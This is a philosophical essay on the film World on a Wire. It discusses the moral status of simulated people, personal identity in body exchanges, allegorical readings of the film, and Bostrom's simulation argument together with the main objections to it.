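A being has moral status when its welfare counts for its own sake in other people's decisions. In *Reality+*, Chalmers considers someone who subjects simulated people to simulated torture. This is horrific if they are conscious and suffer, and perhaps acceptable if they are not. In his summary of the book, *Précis of Reality+*, he concludes that simulated beings can in principle matter as much as humans do. He argues that moral status requires consciousness but not the capacity for pleasure or suffering, so a joyless being who still had experiences would count in full. In a later article, *Sentience and Moral Status*, he somewhat qualifies the claim about consciousness and defends the claim about pleasure and suffering at greater length. Many philosophers disagree with him about joyless beings, but this hardly affects the film, because Nobody and Einstein,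 if they have any experience at all, have a good deal of misery.

If Nobody has moral status, then by deleting him Stiller and Walfang kill a man who has just attempted suicide. His attempt does not amount to consent, any more than it would in a hospital. Their best defence is that an unstable simulation endangers the other 9,000 inhabitants. This might justify deletion if there were no gentler remedy, but there probably is one. The programmers gave the units false memories, so they might have been able to replace the memory that drove him to despair. They might also have paused him or saved a copy to restart later.

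If the deleted unit has no moral status, deleting him is maintenance, and the only loss is information, since Stiller then has to ask Einstein what went wrong. But the institute cannot be sure that he has none, and pausing a unit unnecessarily does far less harm than killing a person. Even someone as doubtful as Godfrey-Smith that a program could be conscious would have some reason to pause him instead, though the chance that any particular program is conscious must be lower than the chance that some program could be.

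Stiller is badly placed to defend the deletion of Christopher Nobody. The operator in the world above later tries to get rid of Stiller because he too has learned what he is, and any objection Stiller could raise would apply equally to Nobody. Senses of Cinema observes that Stiller never questions whether what he discovers is morally legitimate. He works first to prove that he is right and then to stay alive.

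### Einstein takes a body

If the units have moral status, Einstein has a strong complaint. The institute created him, told him that his world was false, and kept him there because it needed his reports. A prisoner in that position may be entitled to escape. But Einstein escapes by trading places with Walfang, who loses his body, his friends and his world. Walfang is hardly an innocent bystander, since he carried out the deletion of the unit Nobody. Still, Einstein is not under immediate attack, and he seems to choose Walfang because Walfang is within reach.

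Walfang is also a simulated person, so denying the units moral status does not make Einstein a malfunction and Walfang its human victim. If being simulated rules out moral status, neither of them has it, and Einstein's theft of Walfang's body wrongs nobody. If it does not, two people have equal claims to one body, and Walfang had it first. To count Walfang but not Einstein, the institute would need some difference between the two levels other than its own position on the upper one.

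### The other Stiller's death

In the film's last exchange of minds, Eva moves Stiller's mind into the operator's body and leaves the operator to die in Stiller's. Cheney, in Strange Horizons, concludes that Eva and Stiller "have collaborated in a murder" and notes that the film's final image is of a dead body. In the filmportal.de synopsis, Eva carries out the exchange alone, so Stiller's share of the guilt depends on how much he knew.

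Whether this is murder depends on the moral status of the units more than the judgement of either of the other acts does. If Stiller has moral status, the operator is in the middle of killing him and has already erased or killed several others. Eva saves Stiller by turning the attack on the operator, which looks like a justified defence of another person unless she had a less deadly way to stop it. If Stiller has no moral status, the operator is only disposing of a program he runs. Eva then kills a human being to preserve something that resembles a man she once loved, and Cheney is right to call it murder.

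Godfrey-Smith's view would lead to a stranger result, assuming Eva's world is the real one. The operator would stop being conscious as soon as his mind left his biological brain, so Eva's exchange would kill him and the police would shoot a figure that was not conscious. The man who woke in his place would be conscious, because he would have a living brain, but he would remember a life that nobody had experienced.

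All this assumes that the man who wakes up is Stiller. Cheney thinks so because the man still has "the same brain patterns". This fits a view, going back to John Locke, that a person goes wherever his memories and character go. The rival view is that a person is a particular living body. If that is right, nobody has changed places. The operator wakes up with Stiller's memories, Stiller dies in the ambush, and Eva has rescued no one. The man in the cafeteria would likewise be Walfang with the delusion that he is Einstein.

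The plot assumes Locke's answer, as do nearly all stories about exchanged bodies. Computers make that answer harder to accept, because the obvious way to move a mind electronically is to copy its pattern and overwrite the original. If Eva had copied Stiller into the operator's body without removing him from his own, the man beside her would have felt just as sure of being Stiller, while the first Stiller walked into the gunfire. Stiller is also himself a copy of the operator. If that copy included the operator's character from before power drove him mad, Eva may have recovered someone close to the man she lost.

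### Television viewers and clockwork extras

Many critics are less interested in whether a computer could feel than in the units as a comment on West Germany in 1973. Senses of Cinema reads virtual reality as a metaphor for a whole society drifting into "self-imposed docility", with television and the press supplying its picture of the world. The missing newspaper story about Lause fits this reading, since the public forgets him as soon as his name leaves the page. Vollmer's remark to a visiting government official, that the man is nothing more than the image others have made of him, fits it too.

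Halter relates the simulation to Fassbinder's work as a director. Viewers of the original broadcast saw a bank of television screens on their own televisions, at a time when video artists were already borrowing the language of computing. Halter thinks the characters resemble identity units because they unknowingly carry out a director's instructions. In this comparison the units are performers, while Senses of Cinema likens them more to the audience. Cheney compares the audience to the operators, who watch other people's lives on a monitor. All three comparisons fit the film's stack of worlds, since Stiller watches the level below him while someone above watches him.

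The allegory and the literal story can both hold, but the allegory does not always suggest that the units are conscious. If the units stand for people whom companies and governments exploit, they must be able to suffer, or there is nothing wrong with using them. If they stand for conformists who have stopped thinking, the allegory works better when they seem empty, and the stiff acting gives many of the characters that quality. Fassbinder's comments, which MoMA quotes, are about computer projections and the suspicion of being one, so he evidently did not regard the literal story as merely a disguise for the allegory.

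Robbins suggests that the blank faces may reflect a general egotism, in which people mentally reduce everyone outside their own circle to "clockwork extras". The blankness would then come partly from the observer, as it may when Stiller calls the units mere circuits. Robbins notices that the waiters and cleaners get this treatment most, and wonders whether Fassbinder is making a point about class. During the fight in the cafeteria, the woman clearing the tables interrupts to ask Stiller whether he still wants his beer. She could be a unit with very little programming or a cleaner who has learned not to get involved.

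## Does the film anticipate the simulation argument?

*World on a Wire* anticipates the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. It does not contain the simulation argument, Nick Bostrom's statistical reason for taking that claim seriously. Both differ from a much older doubt about whether the world is real.

Writers on the story often bring up the older doubt about whether the world we perceive is real. Strange Horizons calls the premise a riff on Plato's cave, whose chained prisoners have only ever seen shadows on a wall and take them for reality. Switchel Philosopher, in *Simulacron-3*, notes that Galouye's novel discusses "cogito ergo sum", Descartes's answer to his own worry that an evil demon might be deceiving him about everything. Descartes did not think the demon was likely, but he only needed it to be possible to ask how anyone knows it isn't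 there.

The simulation hypothesis replaces Descartes's demon with a computer, which Chalmers thinks makes the scenario more realistic and harder to dismiss. But that does not show that the hypothesis is true. The philosopher Preston Greene points out in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018) that Bostrom's argument, unlike Descartes's, uses ordinary beliefs about how technology will develop as evidence for the hypothesis.

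### Bostrom's argument

The scenario in Bostrom's 2003 paper is not the one in *The Matrix*, which Bostrom (2003), in *The Simulation Argument*, a newspaper version of the paper, calls "ridiculous" because its machines keep human brains in tanks to produce power. He is interested in "ancestor simulations", in which an advanced civilisation re-creates its own history, including the minds of the people who lived through it. He argues that at least one of these claims is true:

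1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run ancestor simulations.
2. Almost none of the civilisations that could run them want to.
3. We are almost certainly living in one.

The argument does not establish which of the three claims is true. According to Greene, Bostrom recommends dividing one's confidence among them, which makes the chance that we are simulated about one in three. Godfrey-Smith reports that Chalmers puts it at about 25%. Many accounts leave out the first two claims. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible ways to detect alien technology, presents Bostrom as concluding that simulated minds would vastly outnumber biological ones.

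Bostrom makes two main assumptions. One is substrate neutrality, without which the simulated ancestors might not be conscious. The other is a "bland indifference principle": if most people with experiences like mine are simulated, and I can't tell whether I am, I should think that I probably am.

The proportion comes from a short formula:

f = pN / (pN + 1)

Here f is the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated, p is the share of civilisations that run ancestor simulations, and N is the average number of simulations that each of those civilisations runs. Suppose a typical civilisation has H people before it reaches the stage of running simulations. Then there are, on average, H unsimulated people and pNH simulated ones per civilisation, so H cancels out of the fraction f.

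If one civilisation in a thousand runs ancestor simulations (p = 0.001), and each of those runs a million (N = 1,000,000), then pN is 1,000 and f is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. With N at a million, p has to fall to one in a million before simulated and unsimulated people are equally common. N could also be far higher, since Greene cites as conservative an estimate that one advanced computer could simulate all of human history a million times every second. With N this large, f can be low only if p is extremely small, as it is under each of the first two claims.

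Bostrom's formula assumes that civilisations which run simulations had, on average, the same early population as those which don't. The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas, who argues that he is much more likely to be simulated than not, notes that Bostrom and a co-author published a correction in 2011. Chalmers, in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, also finds a slip in the logic. Bostrom shows that we should be confident we are simulated *if* most people are. It follows only that we should be highly confident that one of his three claims is true, not that one of them must be.

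Chalmers also adds several reasons to Bostrom's two for why simulated people might not outnumber unsimulated people, and calls all such reasons "sim blockers". Conscious simulations may be impossible, for example, or take too much computing power, or simulators may avoid making conscious beings for ethical reasons. We may also be alone in the galaxy and happen never to build simulations. This requires only one civilisation never to build them, instead of nearly all civilisations.

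### Counting the people in Simulacron

If Stiller's world has about as many people as the real world had in 1973, nearly four billion, then Simulacron's 9,000 or so units amount to roughly two for every million people. The institute would have to run more than 400,000 Simulacrons before units outnumbered people. Simulacron alone therefore gives its builders almost no statistical reason to think they are simulated.

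Even two in a million is too high for Stiller, because he knows he is not one of the units he helps to run. The *Online Appendices for Reality+* discuss this objection. Someone who creates simulated people, none of whom has the experience of creating any, can tell that he is not one of them. It is harder to tell if the copies are exact. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth when he learns that its defenders have made ten duplicates of him, each having the same experiences, and will torture any duplicate who presses the button. Elga thinks Dr Evil should conclude that he is probably a duplicate, though many philosophers disagree. Siskins does not face this difficulty with his double in the film, because he can see that the double is the one singing in a top hat.

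Simulacron does give its builders another kind of reason, because it shows that people can make such machines and that someone will pay for them. Greene quotes a later article in which Bostrom says that being about to switch on our own ancestor simulations would be very strong evidence against his first two claims, "leaving us only with the third". The institute is some way short of that, since its computer forecasts the future of a small society and does not replay the whole of history. Fassbinder probably came closest to Bostrom's argument when he remarked that anyone with such a computer has to ask whether he is a projection himself. But he did not ask how many such computers there might be, and without that there is no reason to think that the person is a projection.

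### Objections to the argument

Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone would run simulations of this kind in large numbers. A research project would hardly need to simulate a whole world, and simulating lives like ours for recreation would be rather sadistic. The film shows both motives, research at the institute and recreation in the operator above it, but only one machine per world. Greene gives a reason for running many simulations. To find out what caused the First World War, researchers would have to replay the period many times with slightly different starting conditions and look for trends. The same method would presumably improve Hartmann's twenty-year steel forecast.

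If consciousness needs hardware that works physically like a brain, as Godfrey-Smith suspects, simulated minds also take a lot of resources to make, and N falls. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that if rhythms or other physical processes matter, the simulation should include them, and that critics have to specify what is missing. That demand is fair, but Godfrey-Smith has specified physical processes, and he objects that a computer would only represent them.

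The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that no computer obeying the physics we know could simulate our universe. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* answers that this rules out only a simulation of the entire universe down to the smallest possible length, which Bostrom never proposed. Simulators could take shortcuts. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers gives the example of a bowl of ice that melts with nobody watching, for which the program may need only the water's temperature a day later. Shortcuts are riskier with a hurricane, because it leaves traces everywhere that someone could later analyse and find slightly wrong.

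The physicist Max Tegmark's objection is nearly the opposite of Vazza's. He argues that if we are simulated, the computing power available in our universe is irrelevant, because the simulation runs on a computer in another universe, and we know nothing about that one. Chalmers replies that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains ours. This seems right, but it doesn't show how many simulations the containing world can run.

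Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2026 that most programs that simulate a world would produce much poorer and more chaotic experiences than ours. He also sees no reason to assume that anyone is running them, let alone someone who wants the experiences to be coherent. His point has some force against the bare hypothesis that we are simulated, but less against Bostrom's version, which compares only people whose experiences are like ours. If there are a thousand coherent simulated lives for every unsimulated one, adding a billion chaotic ones does not change that ratio. Bostrom also suggests who would run the simulations, namely civilisations descended from people like us.

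Other critics attack the indifference principle by arguing that a person who sees a real desk has the desk itself as evidence, which a simulated person lacks. Chalmers replies in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that if you know nine out of ten "zebras" in zoos are holograms, you should be 90% confident that the one you are looking at is a hologram, even if it happens to be real. He argues that knowing most people like you are simulated would undermine the evidence of the desk in the same way.

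According to drjo in *Living in a Simulation*, the astronomer David Kipping calculated that the probability of being simulated is always below 50% but approaches that figure as the number of simulations grows. Kipping starts by assuming a 50% chance that nobody runs any simulations. This gives weight to Bostrom's first two claims, so the result is compatible with Bostrom's argument.

### Stiller's evidence

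Stiller starts from anomalies, such as Lause's disappearance, which Einstein and Eva then explain to him. Bostrom's argument relies instead on the relative numbers of simulated and unsimulated people, so it would apply equally well in a world without anomalies.

In Nautilus, Chalmers argues that we could never prove that we are *not* in a simulation, because any evidence could be simulated too. But we could get very strong evidence that we are in one if, for example, the simulators lifted the Sydney Harbour Bridge and turned it upside down, or showed us the program's source code. Even this would not be proof, because wizards or a drug could also explain it.

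By this standard Stiller's early evidence is weak. A conspiracy or a breakdown would explain why nobody else remembers Lause, and his colleagues favour the breakdown. His own memory is also unreliable. Godfrey-Smith points out that anyone who suspects he is in a simulation should suspect that his memories are false as well, and Stiller does remember a romance with Eva that never happened. The surviving copy of the newspaper is better evidence because it does not depend on his memory. However, operators who can rewrite a personnel database could also have planted a newspaper.

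Einstein's appearance in Walfang's body shows Stiller that a mind can move up from Simulacron, but not that there is anything above his own world. Eva's story is better evidence of that, because it explains his headaches, the disappearances and her odd behaviour all at once. The most persuasive evidence comes when he wakes up in her world, but even then he can't be certain, because his old world might have been the real one and the new one a simulation. Chalmers makes the same point in Nautilus about Neo, who he says was too sure of himself after taking the red pill in *The Matrix*.

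In 2012 the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage suggested that if our world is a simulation that divides space into a grid, the grid might leave a trace in high-energy cosmic rays. *The Search for Technosignatures* lists other possible signs of a simulation, including rounding errors in physical laws and shortcuts that save computing resources. The darkness around Stiller's car would be a crude shortcut. *The Thirteenth Floor* has a cruder one. When the hero drives past the edge of the simulated region, he sees the mountains turn into thin green lines. Finding no such signs in our world would be only weak evidence against a simulation, because a better program would hide its shortcuts.

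### Simulators who may be simulated

Bostrom's paper does share the film's idea of simulations within simulations. He considers that simulated people might build their own simulations, so their simulators may also be simulated. Nobody at any level could then be sure that their own world isn't a simulation. Bostrom suggests that this would give everyone a reason to treat the people they simulate well, because someone above them might reward or punish them accordingly.

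The film has the same structure, but the incentive does not restrain its characters. Stiller agrees to delete Christopher Nobody before he suspects that he might be in Nobody's position, and the operator torments Stiller without apparently wondering whether anyone is watching him. The operator dies because of Eva, who lives on his own level.

Running a stack of worlds also takes a lot of computing power. Greene notes that computers in base reality must ultimately do the calculations for every level, so if Eva's world is base reality, her people's machine is running Simulacron too. Bostrom thought our simulators might therefore shut us down just as we were about to start simulations of our own. Something similar happens in Galouye's novel. According to Switchel Philosopher, the people in the world above first try to stop Simulacron-3 by provoking riots against the firm, and when that fails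 they prepare to shut down the hero's world.

### The danger of finding out

Greene turns this worry into an argument about what we should do. He imagines Margaret, a computer scientist who can run millions of simulations of her past. To prevent endless nesting, her program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program herself. Suppose running it is worth 1 to her if she is the original and −1 if she is a simulation, because she then dies, while not running it is worth 0. The simulated Margarets reason as she does. So if she decides to run the program, the original probably did too, which means that millions of copies exist and she is almost certainly one of them. The expected value of running it is then close to −1, so she should not run it.

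The choice is less clear if Margaret counts only what it would cause. Running the program then looks more dangerous the surer she is that she will run it. Greene still thinks running it would be irrational. Stiller is in a slightly better position than Margaret, since his institute has already switched Simulacron on and his world still exists.

Greene argues separately against experiments like the cosmic-ray test, which he compares to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. A test that finds no anomaly is only weak evidence that our world is unsimulated, while one that succeeds might ruin the simulation for its makers. Researchers studying how a historical society would have developed have no use for one that has discovered it is a simulation, so they might end it. Greene adds that physicists would not run a collider experiment with even a 0.001% chance of destroying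 the world unless the benefits were extreme.

The film's operators respond to the same problem by removing the people who find out, one by one, rather than shutting down Stiller's world. This would be a sensible policy for a research project, since it loses only a few units and keeps the experiment running. Greene doubts that researchers would intervene like this, because changing how simulated people think could make the results irrelevant. That concern is unlikely to deter the film's operator, who seems to have stopped caring about research.

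Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) answers Greene's worry by arguing that every civilisation probably goes through a stage of debating whether it is simulated, so simulators would expect this and could not panic each time. In *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024) go further, arguing that the simulators may suspect they are simulated themselves and would then want to study a world that finds out. People who learned the truth would also still have to deal with wars and climate change, so history might carry on much as before.

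That last claim is hard to assess, because no society has been in this position. The film's characters do not carry on as before. Christopher Nobody attempts suicide, Einstein takes over another man's body, and Stiller more or less abandons his job. But they learn the truth alone, while nearly everyone around them denies it or doesn't know it. A discovery announced by physicists and debated on television might be much less upsetting.

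### Has Stiller reached base reality?

The plot gives some support to the view that Stiller ends up in base reality. Eva says so, and she was right about the things he could check, such as the existence of a world above his own. Nothing strange happens once he arrives, but the film ends soon afterward, so this is weak evidence.

Senses of Cinema argues that Stiller has only entered another simulation. It compares his movement between worlds to the illusory movement in Zeno's paradox, and finds the same idea in his surname, since he remains "even more still". The familiar view from the window is weaker evidence for another simulation than it seems, because simulators who want to predict their own society would build a copy of it. Stiller's old world should therefore resemble Eva's whether or not hers is simulated.

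Einstein's escape is better evidence for a further level. Like Stiller, he climbs out of his world, but he arrives in another simulation. The same could have happened to Stiller, though the film never shows that it did. Matthew Cheney, in Strange Horizons, compares the ending to those of Douglas Sirk's Hollywood melodramas, which critics of the 1970s considered happy only on the surface. Greene cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that there may be a ground floor but we wouldn't know it if we reached it, which fits Stiller's position well.

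Chalmers holds that the objects in a simulated world are real and made of bits. He argues that physics describes things by what they do, so a photon is whatever does what photons do in our theories. If we are in a simulation, something digital does this, so photons exist and are digital. Stiller would then be wrong to worry that his cigarette is only somebody's idea of a cigarette. It burns and he can smoke it, so it is a real cigarette made of bits.

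Terry Horgan objects that we are directly acquainted with space in experience, and that nothing inside a computer is arranged in space the way things seem to be to a simulated person. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers replies that physics has already shown space to be unlike what we seem to perceive, yet it is still true that some people are over six feet tall.

Chalmers also thinks a good life is possible in a simulation. Nozick argued against spending one's life in an "experience machine" that supplies any experience a person wants, and 77% of professional philosophers surveyed in 2020 said they would not enter one. But the machine's user lives a life scripted in advance, whereas people in a simulation can make their own choices and deal with one another. Grace Helton objects that simulators might fill a world with people who have no minds, to save resources or avoid causing suffering,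 and Chalmers agrees that life in such a world would be very bad.

Plato's Socrates says that a freed prisoner would put up with almost anything rather than return to the cave. If Chalmers is right, the simulation gave Stiller no comparable reason to leave his world, though he had a good reason to leave because the man who controlled it was trying to kill him.
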